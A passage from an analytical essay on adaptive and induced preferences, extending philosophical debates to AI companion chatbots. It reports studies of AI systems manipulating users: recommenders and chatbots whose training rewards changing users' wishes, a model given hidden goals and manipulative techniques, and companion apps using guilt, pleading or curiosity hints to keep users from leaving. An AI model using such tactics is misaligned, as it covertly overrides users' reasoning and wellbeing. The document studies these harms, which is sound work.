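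Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, accepts the contrast but argues that Elster never said exactly what it consists in. In Colburn's view, a preference is suspect if its explanation can hold only while it is hidden from the person. An unconscious origin isn't enough, because people seldom decide to become hungry, and nobody objects to wanting dinner. He borrows an example in which a cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film. People in the audience want ice cream and believe they want it for its taste. If one of them learns about the adverts, she will either find her own reasons for wanting it or come to see the wish as an unwelcome craving. Similarly, the fox couldn't go on believing that the grapes are sour if he knew that he believed it only because they were out of reach. Colburn calls this covert influence and objects to it because it undermines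 autonomy, which he defines as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly.

In Sen's account, people can adapt their desires to their circumstances without being deceived. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, a textbook chapter by the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, quotes his remark that practical possibility affects "what we dare to desire and what we are pained not to get". A farm labourer may know that other people eat meat every day, and avoid wanting it because wanting it would hurt. Sen's main concern is that measures of happiness or fulfilled desires can mislead, because someone who is hungry, homeless and ill can score high on them if she has learned to enjoy small mercies.

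Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, judges preferences by what they are for as well as how they formed. Many adults once dreamed of becoming a great opera singer and gave the dream up without ever deciding to. Nussbaum thinks this is often a good thing, so an unconscious adjustment isn't enough to discredit a preference. She also discusses educational videos that an organisation of self-employed women made to make women more aware of their options. She argues that we call the resulting change in their preferences progress only because we already believe that self-respect and economic independence are good, and that we wouldn't call it progress if the videos had persuaded the women to hide in the house all day.

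Khader combines the two approaches in a three-part definition, which Robeyns quotes. An adaptive preference is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it in circumstances that don't favour her flourishing, and we don't think she would have formed it in better ones. The third part is the hardest to check, because nobody can observe what she would have wanted in better circumstances.

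### How well each step holds up

Sen's best-known evidence for the first step comes from a survey of widows and widowers in India in 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (Begon, 2015) reports that 48.5% of the widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with only 2.5% of the widows, even though the widows suffered more from malnutrition and related illness. A government that used these answers to allocate medical care would have prioritised the men.

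But the survey asked people about their health, not about what they wanted. A widow who said she was in good health may have badly wanted better health but seen no point in complaining. Expectations can fall while preferences stay the same. If a villager who never mentioned her dirty well demands clean water as soon as she hears that the council can supply it, she probably wanted it all along.

Tania Burchardt's research on British teenagers comes closer to testing the first step. She used a study of people born in 1970 and looked at sixteen-year-olds who could stay in full-time education. Whether they chose to stay depended heavily on past deprivation and experiences of inequality. We would expect this if deprivation lowers aspirations, though poorer teenagers may also have had less information or greater need of a wage. David Clark reviewed the evidence in development studies and found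 only limited support for adaptation. Robeyns concludes that adaptation is real but warns researchers against seeing it where it doesn't exist.

The second step needs a standard of deprivation that doesn't depend on what people want. The widows are deprived by such a standard, since malnutrition weakens people whether or not they mind it. It is much harder to show that Ana is deprived. She is content and has a job, a home and a monthly evening out, so a defender of preference satisfaction can ask in what sense she is deprived, and object that the argument assumes what it set out to prove. The critic then has to explain why friendship is good for people who don't want more of it. London and Heidari tried to do this by arguing that friendship matters to a very wide range of life plans.

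Even if we accept the first two steps, the argument shows only that satisfaction isn't all of welfare. Satisfaction can still be part of welfare, because if two widows are equally undernourished but one is content and the other miserable, the content one is surely better off. The argument is also a weak objection to treating preferences only as evidence of welfare, since we can give less weight to a preference when we have reason to think it has adapted.

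### When adjusting is sensible

Elster's chapter opens with La Fontaine's version of the fable, which ends with the question of whether the fox's response wasn't better than complaining. The chapter also quotes the prayer for serenity to accept what we can't change. People who keep wanting what they can't have are often miserable, and they may neglect good things they could have. A widower who eventually stops wishing for his wife's company at breakfast and comes to enjoy the newspaper hasn't obviously gone wrong.

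*In defense of adaptive preferences*, by the philosopher Bruckner, argues that many preferences that others have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. Bruckner uses "adaptive preferences" broadly, to cover preferences that people form or change in response to their feasible options. Such preferences are very common, since people choose careers, towns and partners from the options they have. Bruckner doesn't defend all of them, and he offers a way to separate the rational and worthy ones from the rest.

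Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, also claims that Colburn's argument fails to show anything wrong with preferences that form covertly. Suppose a man joins a choir because he wants his neighbours' approval, but sincerely believes that he joined for the music. He couldn't keep believing this if he saw his real motive, so the influence is covert. Yet ten years of singing may have been very good for him. Even if Colburn's account shows that the choice wasn't fully the man's own, it could still have turned out well for him.

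So satisfying an adapted preference isn't necessarily bad for the person. But her lack of complaint may have a cause other than how good her life is, which is a reason to look at her life directly.

### Whether better information would be enough

The fox is an easy case for supporters of informed preference, because he would want the grapes again if he knew they were ripe. They can also distinguish between Nussbaum's videos without assuming that economic independence is good. A video that shows women what work they could do gives them information, while one that teaches them they were made for abuse tells them something false.

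Adaptive preferences are harder to deal with when they persist even though the person knows the facts. A widow can know exactly how much food she needs and how much her brother-in-law eats, and still not want more. Nussbaum therefore treats informed preference only as a helpful guide, and gives a habitual wish for something on her list of central capabilities more weight than a well-considered wish to go without it. Her position is consistent, but it relies on the list to decide what matters and uses preferences for little more than confirmation.

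An informed-preference theorist can reply that being informed about food includes having eaten well, so we should ask what the widow would want after a year of proper meals. This brings the theory closer to Begon's test of whether people had an opportunity when they formed their preference. But after that year, some widows might still prefer to give the extra food to their children. The theorist then has to accept that hunger serves those women's preferences, or admit that something besides preferences matters to their welfare.

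The theorist could also count a preference only if the person would endorse how she came to have it. Colburn discusses a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman that shows why this may not work. A woman raised to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, and wishes she didn't have such disobedient wants. On reflection, she sides with obedience, but the standards she uses to reflect also come from her upbringing, so her reluctance to wash the dishes may be the one preference that is really her own.

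### Calling other people's preferences adaptive

Calling a preference adaptive can discredit the person who holds it. Critics, including Khader, complain that Western feminists have described women in poor countries as defective agents who don't know what is good for them. But *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of lay opinion about a woman who endures domestic violence, found that people often attributed adaptive attitudes to her but tended to see those attitudes as rational and free, and as reflecting who she is. This suggests that a preference can be adaptive without being foolish, though it doesn't show that the woman is well off.

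Khader argues that the widows may have reasoned well. If a mother can't get more food, feeding her children first may be the best thing she can do, because she loves them and because they may look after her later. Khader lists three mistakes outsiders make. They treat a lack of options as a fact about someone's psychology, they overlook what a person gained in exchange for what she gave up, and they fail to recognise good lives in an unfamiliar culture or class. Researchers who study AI users could make all three. For example, a night-shift nurse who talks to a chatbot at four in the morning may want human company as much as anyone but have no friends who are awake.

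Khader's remedy is to involve the people concerned. A development worker who suspects that their preference is adaptive first discusses with them how it affects their basic flourishing. If the discussion supports her suspicion, she and they look together for a way to change things. She still brings a view of what flourishing requires, but they can tell her that she has misunderstood their situation.

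The dispute about disability is sharper, because many disabled people value their lives as they are. Barnes (2009), who regards disabled people as a legitimate minority group, also objects to how Nussbaum's approach would treat such preferences. If a disability means lacking a central capability, someone who prefers her disabled life prefers a life that is worse by the standard of Nussbaum's list, and anyone applying the approach will set her judgement aside. Barnes proposes instead that we can trust preferences that arise from facts about who a person is, such as her sex, sexuality or disability, but have reason to distrust those that result from social wrongs, as when a kidnap victim becomes attached to the kidnapper.

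Begon replies that capability theorists needn't exclude most disabled people. A deaf person can have every central capability in a society that teaches and works in sign language, since using one's senses doesn't have to mean using all five. Begon also separates two things that people mean when they call a preference adaptive. A preference may be a poor guide to what is good for the person who has it, or a poor guide to what she and others are entitled to. Begon's own examples cover every combination:

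| | Poor guide to what people are owed | Acceptable guide to what people are owed |
|---|---|---|
| Poor guide to the person's own good | A kidnap victim who doesn't want to be free | The fox, who would be better off with the grapes but has no right to them |
| Good guide to the person's own good | A widow who sensibly puts her children's meals first | Someone who wants enough to eat |

We can therefore reject the widow's satisfaction as a reason to cut her food aid without calling her irrational. The same distinction applies to AI systems. The housebound man may be right to prefer his companion chatbot to the company he can get. But if the council closes the lunch club because he and others like him say they are happy with their chatbots, it treats a sensible response to poor options as proof that they need nothing better.

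This distinction doesn't remove all of the insult. *Disability, rationality, and justice*, a chapter that draws the same distinction, says that only preferences of the first kind are irrational but that both kinds are nonautonomous. A person who has made the best of a bad situation may resent being told that her preference isn't autonomous. Begon also accepts that people with severe paralysis or chronic pain shouldn't be able to veto a capability that everyone else considers central, even if they sincerely say they flourish without it.

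### Adaptation within the capability approach

Capability theorists can count the widow as deprived whatever she says, which gives them an advantage over anyone who relies on her satisfaction. But adapted preferences can still affect their results. If people choose the list of capabilities by a public vote, those who have learned to expect little may leave off things they think they could never have. Begon also argues that Nussbaum's method is circular, because people's judgements help to confirm the list, but Nussbaum counts those judgements as reliable only if people value what is on it. Begon would instead trust people's rejection of an opportunity only if they have had that opportunity, a test that doesn't depend on whether they value it.

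Adaptation can also affect what people choose from the options they have. Robeyns points out that someone may have a capability but believe that she doesn't, or that she shouldn't use it. An evaluator who looks only at capabilities will then assume that she freely chose not to use it. Burchardt's teenagers were all able to stay in education, so a measure of capabilities alone would show no loss for those who left.

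The user who wrongly believes that her friends are tired of her is in a similar position. They would still welcome her back, so a capability measure may record no harm from the chatbot she talks to instead, while an informed-preference measure would record one. An evaluator could detect this harm by also counting functionings, such as how often she sees people, but would then have to distinguish her from Ben, who also stays in and is content to do so.

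### Adaptation or a change of mind

Suppose the chatbot did nothing to steer Ana's wishes (systems that do so raise further problems). Her evenings with friends became rarer, and at some point she stopped wanting them. Her wishes may have adapted to her having fewer friends to see, or she may simply have changed her mind about how to spend her time. To tell which, we would need to know:

- What options she had when her wish faded. If she lost interest while her friends were still ringing every week, their absence can't explain it. If they had stopped ringing months earlier, it might.
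- What she gained in exchange. She may have been exhausted after work and valued quiet evenings more than company, in which case she made a trade.
- Whether she would choose differently if the options came back, for example if two old friends asked her to join them every Thursday.
- How she explains the change, and whether she would still accept the explanation after seeing the order of events. If she says that her friends were dull, did she think so while she was still seeing them?
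- Whether she endorses how she changed. She might be glad to have outgrown her old circle, or she might be content now and still wish that it hadn't happened this way.

No single answer would settle the matter. Ana might turn down the Thursday invitation because she is out of practice and dreads the first evening, so it would be better to ask her again after she had gone several times. If she then wanted to keep going, that would suggest her contentment had depended on having no invitations, though she might also have acquired a new taste for company. Her endorsement could be part of the adaptation, as in Friedman's case.

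Together, the answers could make one account much more likely than the other. In one possible history, Ana grew bored with the weekly evenings in spring, told her friends she would come once a month, and later turned down invitations without regret. In another, she kept meaning to go but was tired, her friends stopped asking in the autumn, and by Christmas she was telling people the evenings had never been much fun. When an old friend rang, she went, and came home wondering why she had stopped. She would rate the chatbot the same and spend as many hours with it in both histories.

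Only Elster's definition clearly covers the second history, because Ana came to think less of the evenings once she couldn't have them, without noticing why. Khader's covers it only if one evening a month is inconsistent with basic flourishing, and many people live well on less. Begon's test gives an unclear answer, because Ana knows from years of weekly evenings what she is giving up, but formed her present preference after she had lost them. Most of the literature concerns people who never had the opportunity they lack or who live in severe hardship, whereas users of a leisure product can lose an opportunity they once had and still be comfortable.

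If her preferences have adapted, her contentment is no longer a good reason to deny that the chatbot harmed her, but the adaptation doesn't show that it did. Showing harm would also require evidence that she lost something valuable and would have kept it without the chatbot. If her friends had moved abroad for work, she would have lost her evenings with them anyway, and a chatbot that helped her to stop missing them may have done her good.

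There is no direct evidence yet on how common the second history is. None of the research Robeyns discusses concerns AI users, and no published study appears to have tested whether people who use chatbots want less company because they have less of it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found that social media use can become a habit, which is different from ceasing to want the alternatives. Researchers could test this directly by asking people what they want from their friendships before they start using a companion app, recording whether their friends keep inviting them, and later arranging regular company for some of those who say they no longer miss it.

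## Manipulation, and systems that change what users want

Suppose that the chatbot did steer Ana's wishes. It praised her evenings at home, asked what her friends had ever done for her, and was always available when they were busy. After a year, she preferred its company to theirs. This is an induced preference, because the system caused it. If we measure harm by how satisfied Ana is, the chatbot can score better either by giving her more of what she wants or by changing what she wants to something it can easily supply.

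Suppose Ana scores two ways of living from 0 to 10. In one, she spends most of her free time with the chatbot, as she does now. In the other, she spends most of it with friends, as she did before.

| Wishes used for scoring | Mostly with the chatbot | Mostly with friends | Effect of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's wishes a year ago | 3 | 8 | Loss of 5 |
| Ana's wishes now | 9 | 2 | Gain of 7 |
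| The wishes she would have now without the chatbot | 4 | 7 | Loss of 3 |

The rows differ only in the standard used to judge Ana's life. An ordinary satisfaction survey would mix these standards, because each answer would reflect her wishes at the time. A year ago, when she spent her time mostly with friends, she would have answered 8. Now she spends it mostly with the chatbot and would answer 9. The company could report that her satisfaction had risen by one point, although her life is five points worse by her old wishes.

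### How training can reward a change of wishes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gave this problem a mathematical form. In the usual model of a system that learns by trial and error, the world is in some state $s$, the system takes an action $a$, and a fixed reward function scores the result. The system learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that makes the total score as high as possible. Carroll and colleagues add the user's cognitive state $\theta$, which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates what happens. Each action can change both the world and the user:

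$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim \mathcal{T}(\,\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

The reward function $R_\theta$ now depends on the user's wishes, $\theta$, so the same event can score well under one set of wishes and badly under another. If no policy is best under every set of wishes the user might come to have, someone has to choose which set to judge policies by.

In the paper's main example, a recommender can show conspiracy theories to a man who doesn't want to see them. He scores the first one at −100 by his original wishes, but it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at 100. If the system adds up the score he gives at each step, showing him conspiracy theories produces the higher total from the third step onwards. Recommenders trained by trial and error on clicks add up scores in roughly this way.

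The same calculation works for Ana. Suppose the chatbot takes two months to change her wishes. During those months she spends most of her time with it but scores that life at 3. Afterwards she scores the same life at 9. Without the chatbot's influence, she would have kept seeing her friends and scored every month at 8.

| Months counted | Total if the chatbot changes her wishes | Total if it leaves her alone |
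|---|---|---|
| 6 | 42 | 48 |
| 12 | 96 | 96 |
| 24 | 204 | 192 |

A system trained to raise her total over six months would leave her wishes as they are, while one trained to raise it over two years would change them. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases in which the user has two possible sets of wishes and can't go back to the first after switching. If the long-run average score is higher after the switch, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the switch.

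Making a system plan less far ahead doesn't solve the problem, because some harmful influence is rewarded immediately. Misleading headlines raise clicks today but make users distrust the recommendations later, so only a system that plans further ahead is rewarded for avoiding them. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning horizons. Their deliberately simple examples show that training can reward changing what users want, but not how often it does so in real products. Training can have this effect without anyone at the company intending it, as long as the company trains the system on users' satisfaction or engagement and the system can influence them.

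### Which wishes should count

The three rows of Ana's table correspond to three of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare:

$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

$$U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t} R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

$$U_{\text{natural}} = \sum_{t} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

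Here $\theta_0$ is the user's wishes at the start and $\theta_H$ is her wishes at the end. Under the policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ the system does nothing, so the third formula scores each step by the wishes the user would probably have had by then without the system.

If the chatbot is judged by Ana's earlier wishes, it can no longer improve its score by changing them. But people also change for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a client wants at the start, when he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and keeps encouraging those patterns even if he would have come to question them. Judging by earlier wishes also doesn't stop a system from influencing people. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his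 original ambition would push him into that life.

The case for judging by Ana's present wishes is that people learn from experience. She has now lived both with and without the chatbot, whereas a year ago she could only guess what life with it would be like. But this standard lets the system influence her in any way, as long as she approves by the end. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training assistants on human ratings comes close to this standard, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when any flattery in it has already affected them.

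The third standard separates the chatbot's influence from everything else that happened to Ana that year. She would have become slightly less keen on her evenings out even without the chatbot, so the loss is 3 by this standard and 5 by her earlier wishes. A trial could estimate, on average, what people would want without a chatbot. Researchers could give half of a group of volunteers a companion app immediately, make the other half wait a year, and then ask those who had waited to score both ways of living.

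But people's wishes don't always develop well when they are left alone. If a chatbot helped a heavy drinker stop wanting alcohol, this standard would judge it by what he would have wanted had he kept drinking. Carroll and colleagues object more generally that using the standard means giving up on helping people improve on the wishes they would have had anyway.

They also propose a more cautious rule, under which a policy $\pi$ is acceptable only if every set of wishes that the user could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

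$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta.$$

$EU_\theta$ is the expected total score judged by the wishes $\theta$, and $\Theta$ is the set of wishes within reach. The rule would have kept the chatbot from drawing Ana into her present life, which she would have scored at 3 instead of 8. Yet if we apply the rule today and "doing nothing" means leaving her as she is, it also forbids taking the chatbot away, because that would lower her score by her present wishes from 9 to 2. The rule therefore protects whichever situation exists when we start applying it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that in practice it would probably often recommend doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues accept that it may be too restrictive, but add that if a system can't do anything unambiguously good, its makers should ask whether to build it.

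Carroll and colleagues find that none of the eight objectives reliably avoids both undesirable influence and excessive caution. They also point out that the same numbers can describe a case we would judge the opposite way. Suppose a man takes up the violin with an AI tutor. A year ago he scored evenings of practice at 3 and evenings of television at 8. Now he scores them at 9 and 2, and without the tutor he would have scored them at 4 and 7. These are the same as Ana's scores, but few people would say the tutor harmed him. Either playing the violin is worth more than an evening with a chatbot, or the tutor changed his mind in a better way.

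### What makes influence manipulative

Theories of manipulation concern the way in which someone's mind was changed. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, find four features that definitions draw on:

- Incentive: in training, the system earns a higher reward if it changes the user's behaviour, beliefs or wishes.
- Intent: the system reliably acts on such an incentive, through something that works like planning.
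- Covertness: the user is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.
- Harm: the influence leaves her worse off.

Each feature is difficult to use. An incentive isn't necessary for manipulation, since a chatbot can learn manipulative phrases from its internet training text. It isn't sufficient either, because a system may never discover the manipulative behavior that its incentive rewards. The paper's sense of intent doesn't require consciousness. On one account it discusses, a system intends an action if it had alternatives and none of them was better according to its own goals and picture of the world. However, researchers can't easily read a chatbot's goals or picture of the world from its internal workings. They could instead test for intent by blocking one form of influence, such as pleading, and seeing whether the system finds another way to the same result.

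It is hard to establish whether a system influences users covertly by asking them, because they often misunderstand how software works and may say yes simply because someone has asked. Not everything that people call manipulation is harmful. For example, if a form registers people as organ donors unless they object, many more will be donors because of inertia, and some regard this as manipulation with a good result.

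The philosophers Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weak points in how they decide. Manipulation threatens autonomy because it is covert, and people can't resist or consent to an influence they haven't noticed. Robert Noggle, another philosopher, focuses instead on what the influence produces in its target, which he calls a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or unwarranted guilt.

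The two accounts can conflict. If a companion begs a user not to leave, saying that it exists only for her, the plea is not hidden. On Noggle's account, it is manipulative if it makes her feel guilt that the situation doesn't warrant. To call it manipulative, defenders of the hidden-influence account would have to say that something else is hidden, perhaps that the company uses the line to keep people talking.

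Neither account clearly applies to a feed that gradually gives its users a taste for shorter videos because this raises engagement. The influence is hidden, but possibly nobody intended it, and a taste for short videos isn't obviously a mistake. So the problem that Carroll, Foote and the others describe can arise without clearly counting as manipulation under either definition. The philosopher Baron offers a broader idea of intent, which requires only that a manipulator has some aim and is reckless about how to achieve it. A company that trained a feed on engagement and never checked what this did to users might meet that condition.

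### Process harm and outcome harm

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation as persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion instead offers evidence and reasons, and succeeds only if the person finds them sound after examining them.

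On this definition, manipulation always does process harm, because it fails to respect the person's deliberation. It does outcome harm only if it changes what she believes or does and the change is bad for her. For example, a shopping assistant might invent a deadline to sell a woman a phone. If she ignores it, the assistant has done only process harm. If she buys a phone she can't afford, it has done outcome harm too. If she needed the phone, the assistant has still wronged her, but it has left her better off. The EU's AI Act prohibits some manipulative AI practices, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

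The welfare measures mostly detect outcomes, and they detect different ones:

- A consumption measure records a loss if the woman pays more than the phone is worth to her. But if a system makes her want its product more, she will ask for more money to give it up, and the measure records a gain.
- A preference measure can include process harm if she wants nobody to manipulate her, as most people probably do. It misses an induced preference if it uses only her present wishes.
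- A capability measure detects influence that lastingly weakens her practical reason, which is on Nussbaum's list, or that costs her real opportunities. A single failed trick does neither.
- Subjective well-being registers her anger if she notices the trick, but nothing if she doesn't.

None of these measures fully captures a failed attempt at manipulation that the user never notices. The attempt leaves her no worse off, except perhaps because she wanted no such attempt to happen. It may be clearer to call the attempt a wrong and prohibit it on that ground, without claiming that it reduces her welfare.

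### Google DeepMind's experiments

Akbulut and colleagues tried to measure both kinds of harm with Google's model Gemini 3 Pro. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, for example on whether to support a policy or how to divide $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

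1. In the first, participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use specific manipulative techniques.
2. In the second, the model had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive anyone or make up facts.
3. In the third, participants read a set of cards that also favoured one side, and used no AI.

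Afterwards, participants gave their view again. The researchers counted a belief as reversed if someone who had leaned against the promoted side crossed the midpoint, and as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already agreed moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Participants could then sign a petition or ask to see an adviser. They could also use some of their bonus to donate, invest or buy a trial of a food supplement. The researchers had invented the charities, funds and supplements, but participants believed their money was at stake.

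The table gives odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who showed it divided by the number who didn't, and an odds ratio above 1 means the outcome was more likely with the model than with the cards. The first figure in each cell is for the model told to manipulate, and the second is for the model given only a goal.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
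| Belief strengthened | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Belief reversed | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Signed petition or asked for adviser | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

In finance, the manipulative model had a large effect on beliefs. Among participants who had leaned the other way, 65% changed sides after talking to it, compared with 35% of those who read the cards. Its effect on what participants did with their money was smaller. In finance, 62% invested some of their bonus after talking to the model, compared with 52% after reading the cards. In the other two domains, the effect on money wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero. In health, the model given only a goal was less effective than the cards at strengthening beliefs, perhaps because its safety training made it repetitive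 or because the cards took the form of reviews by other people.

The researchers measured process harm by having a second language model look for eight manipulative cues in the conversations about policy. These included appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency and attempts to make users doubt the people and institutions around them. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a goal. But the two versions didn't differ significantly in how often they changed people's views on policy or moved them to act.

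Several things could explain why more cues didn't bring more success. Some cues seem to backfire. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change of belief, while blaming an out-group and sowing doubt about the user's surroundings were correlated with more. But a model may also turn to guilt when a user is already resisting. Both versions also used ordinary arguments, which may account for most of the persuasion. The count of cues is also imprecise, because the second model's labels were 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate against human judgements on a set of difficult ones.

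The outcome figures are therefore evidence of persuasion, and only indirectly of outcome harm. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have changed their minds about the funds because a conversation helped them understand the details better than cards did. We also can't say that someone who moved to the risky fund was worse off. The researchers couldn't ethically do participants real damage. They measured beliefs straight after the conversation, so we don't know whether anyone's preferences changed for long. They also found differences between countries on every measure, mostly between India and the other two, so a company can't test a system in one country and assume the results hold elsewhere.

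### Companion apps and goodbyes

The DeepMind study did not cover companionship, where users may have the most reason to fear losing control over their time. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what companion apps do when a user says goodbye. People often say goodbye to chatbots instead of just closing the app. In three sets of conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share could exceed half in long conversations.

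The researchers then tested six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played a user who exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. Two people read the companions' replies and marked those that put emotional pressure on the user to stay. These made up 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation designed for well-being, produced no such replies, so companion apps don't inevitably pressure users to stay. The test used simulated users and very short conversations, and real users with a longer history might receive different replies.

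De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the pressure works by having 1,161 American adults talk to an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent |
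|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| Hints that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
| Acts out grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Protests that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 |

Enjoyment wasn't why participants stayed. Their answers to a questionnaire suggested that they stayed out of curiosity after the hint. All five replies also seemed to make them angry, which led them to write more but not to stay longer. In about three quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the participant repeated that he or she wanted to leave, and in 43% the participant was being polite. A platform that inferred preferences from behaviour would have counted all of this as a wish for more conversation.

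The hint kept people longest and drew the fewest negative reactions (4%, compared with 33% when Jessie pretended to grab the user's arm). Pleading had the weakest effect of the five tactics, which fits DeepMind's finding that appeals to guilt were associated with less persuasion. In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative goodbyes also made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it, especially when the language was coercive or needy. A company that watched its long-term figures would therefore have reason to drop the crudest tactics, but much less reason to drop the hint, which worked best.

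Outcome harm in each case is small. The hint kept participants about 82 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye did. If it worked every night, it would take a little over eight hours a year, but it would probably stop working. Participants also hadn't decided to leave, since the researchers told them when to say goodbye. Process harm is easier to establish, because the replies pressured people who had just said what they wanted to do.

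### When manipulation pays

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi, Malekian and Ozdaglar, in *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), ask when a platform's data about its users lower consumer welfare. In their model, a platform offers products to a user who learns only gradually how good they are. Some products are glossy, meaning for a while they seem better than they are. Data from earlier users let the platform predict which products will be glossy. This knowledge helps the user if the gloss wears off quickly and harms her if it lasts. A wider range of products can increase the harm, because it gives the platform more glossy, low-quality products to choose from.

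In an invented example, a platform can offer a woman a good app or a glossy one over 20 weeks. The good app is worth $10 a week to her and costs $6. The glossy app is worth $2 a week and costs $8, but she pays for it because it seems worth more. When she notices that it isn't, she leaves the platform for good.

| | Platform earns | User gains or loses |
|---|---|---|
| Good app for 20 weeks | $120 | Gains $80 |
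| Glossy app, noticed after 5 weeks | $40 | Loses $30 |
| Glossy app, noticed after 18 weeks | $144 | Loses $108 |

The platform does better by offering the good app if she would notice after five weeks, but the glossy one if it would take her 18 weeks. A platform without the data couldn't pick out the glossy app on purpose.

A consumption measure can register this kind of manipulation if it uses what the app is really worth to her rather than what she was willing to pay while she was misled. Her preferences stay the same and only her beliefs are wrong, so when she finds out, she will agree that she lost money. Induced preferences are harder to deal with. If the app had changed her tastes, she might never find out, and she would go on thinking that it was worth the price.

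### Education, advice and legitimate change

If every induced preference counted as harm, teachers would do harm for a living. A good literature teacher wants pupils who don't care for novels to end up wanting to read them, and a friend's advice can change what someone wants from a career. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues point out that influence of this kind may be the main purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. Kanwal and Tran go further and argue that people form their preferences through interaction with other people and with tools, so that a system in constant use can't avoid shaping them. They propose five limits on how it may do so, which can serve as marks of legitimate change:

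- Inner coherence: the system doesn't set a person's immediate wants against her longer-term goals and values.
- Reflective endorsement: looking back at the end, she approves of the course her life has taken.
- Bounded influence: her wishes don't move too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have been.
- Epistemic integrity: the factual beliefs behind her wishes don't become less accurate.
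- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain it is what she really wants, the more the system keeps her options open.

The third limit has a simple formula. Let $\Delta_t$ be the distance at time $t$ between the wishes a person is expected to have with the system and those she would be expected to have under some comparison, such as no system or a human tutor. Then

$$\sum_t \Delta_t \le B \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max} \text{ for all } t,$$

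where $B$ limits the total influence and $\delta_{\max}$ the influence at any one time. Kanwal and Tran list several ways to measure the distance, depending on how one represents preferences, but they don't choose between them or set values for either limit. They present the whole framework as a starting point.

Ana and the violinist have identical scores, so they make a good test. Bounded influence can't separate them, because it measures how far a person's wishes moved, and theirs moved equally far. Reflective endorsement can't separate them either, because both approve of their present lives. Kanwal and Tran judge by the wishes a person has at the end, so a system could pass by producing the approval itself. A system could also produce inner coherence by removing one of two conflicting values. Ana may once have felt torn between comfort and friendship, but she no longer does because she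 has stopped valuing friendship.

The other two marks better distinguish the violinist's case from Ana's. He can put down his instrument and watch television tonight, while she can't easily get her friends back. If the chatbot also led her to believe, wrongly, that they were tired of her, her new wishes rest on a false belief, unlike his. But if the chatbot told her nothing false and her friends would still welcome her, the change in her would satisfy both marks, even though the chatbot had deliberately turned her against them.

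Covertness also suggests asking whether the influence would still work if the user knew about it, a test close to Colburn's account of adaptive preferences. If the tutor tells its pupil that it starts with easy tunes so that he will enjoy himself and want to continue, he will probably carry on. But Ben might log off earlier if he knew why his companion says each night that it will miss him. The test isn't perfect, because people who know exactly how a product is designed to tempt them can still be tempted.

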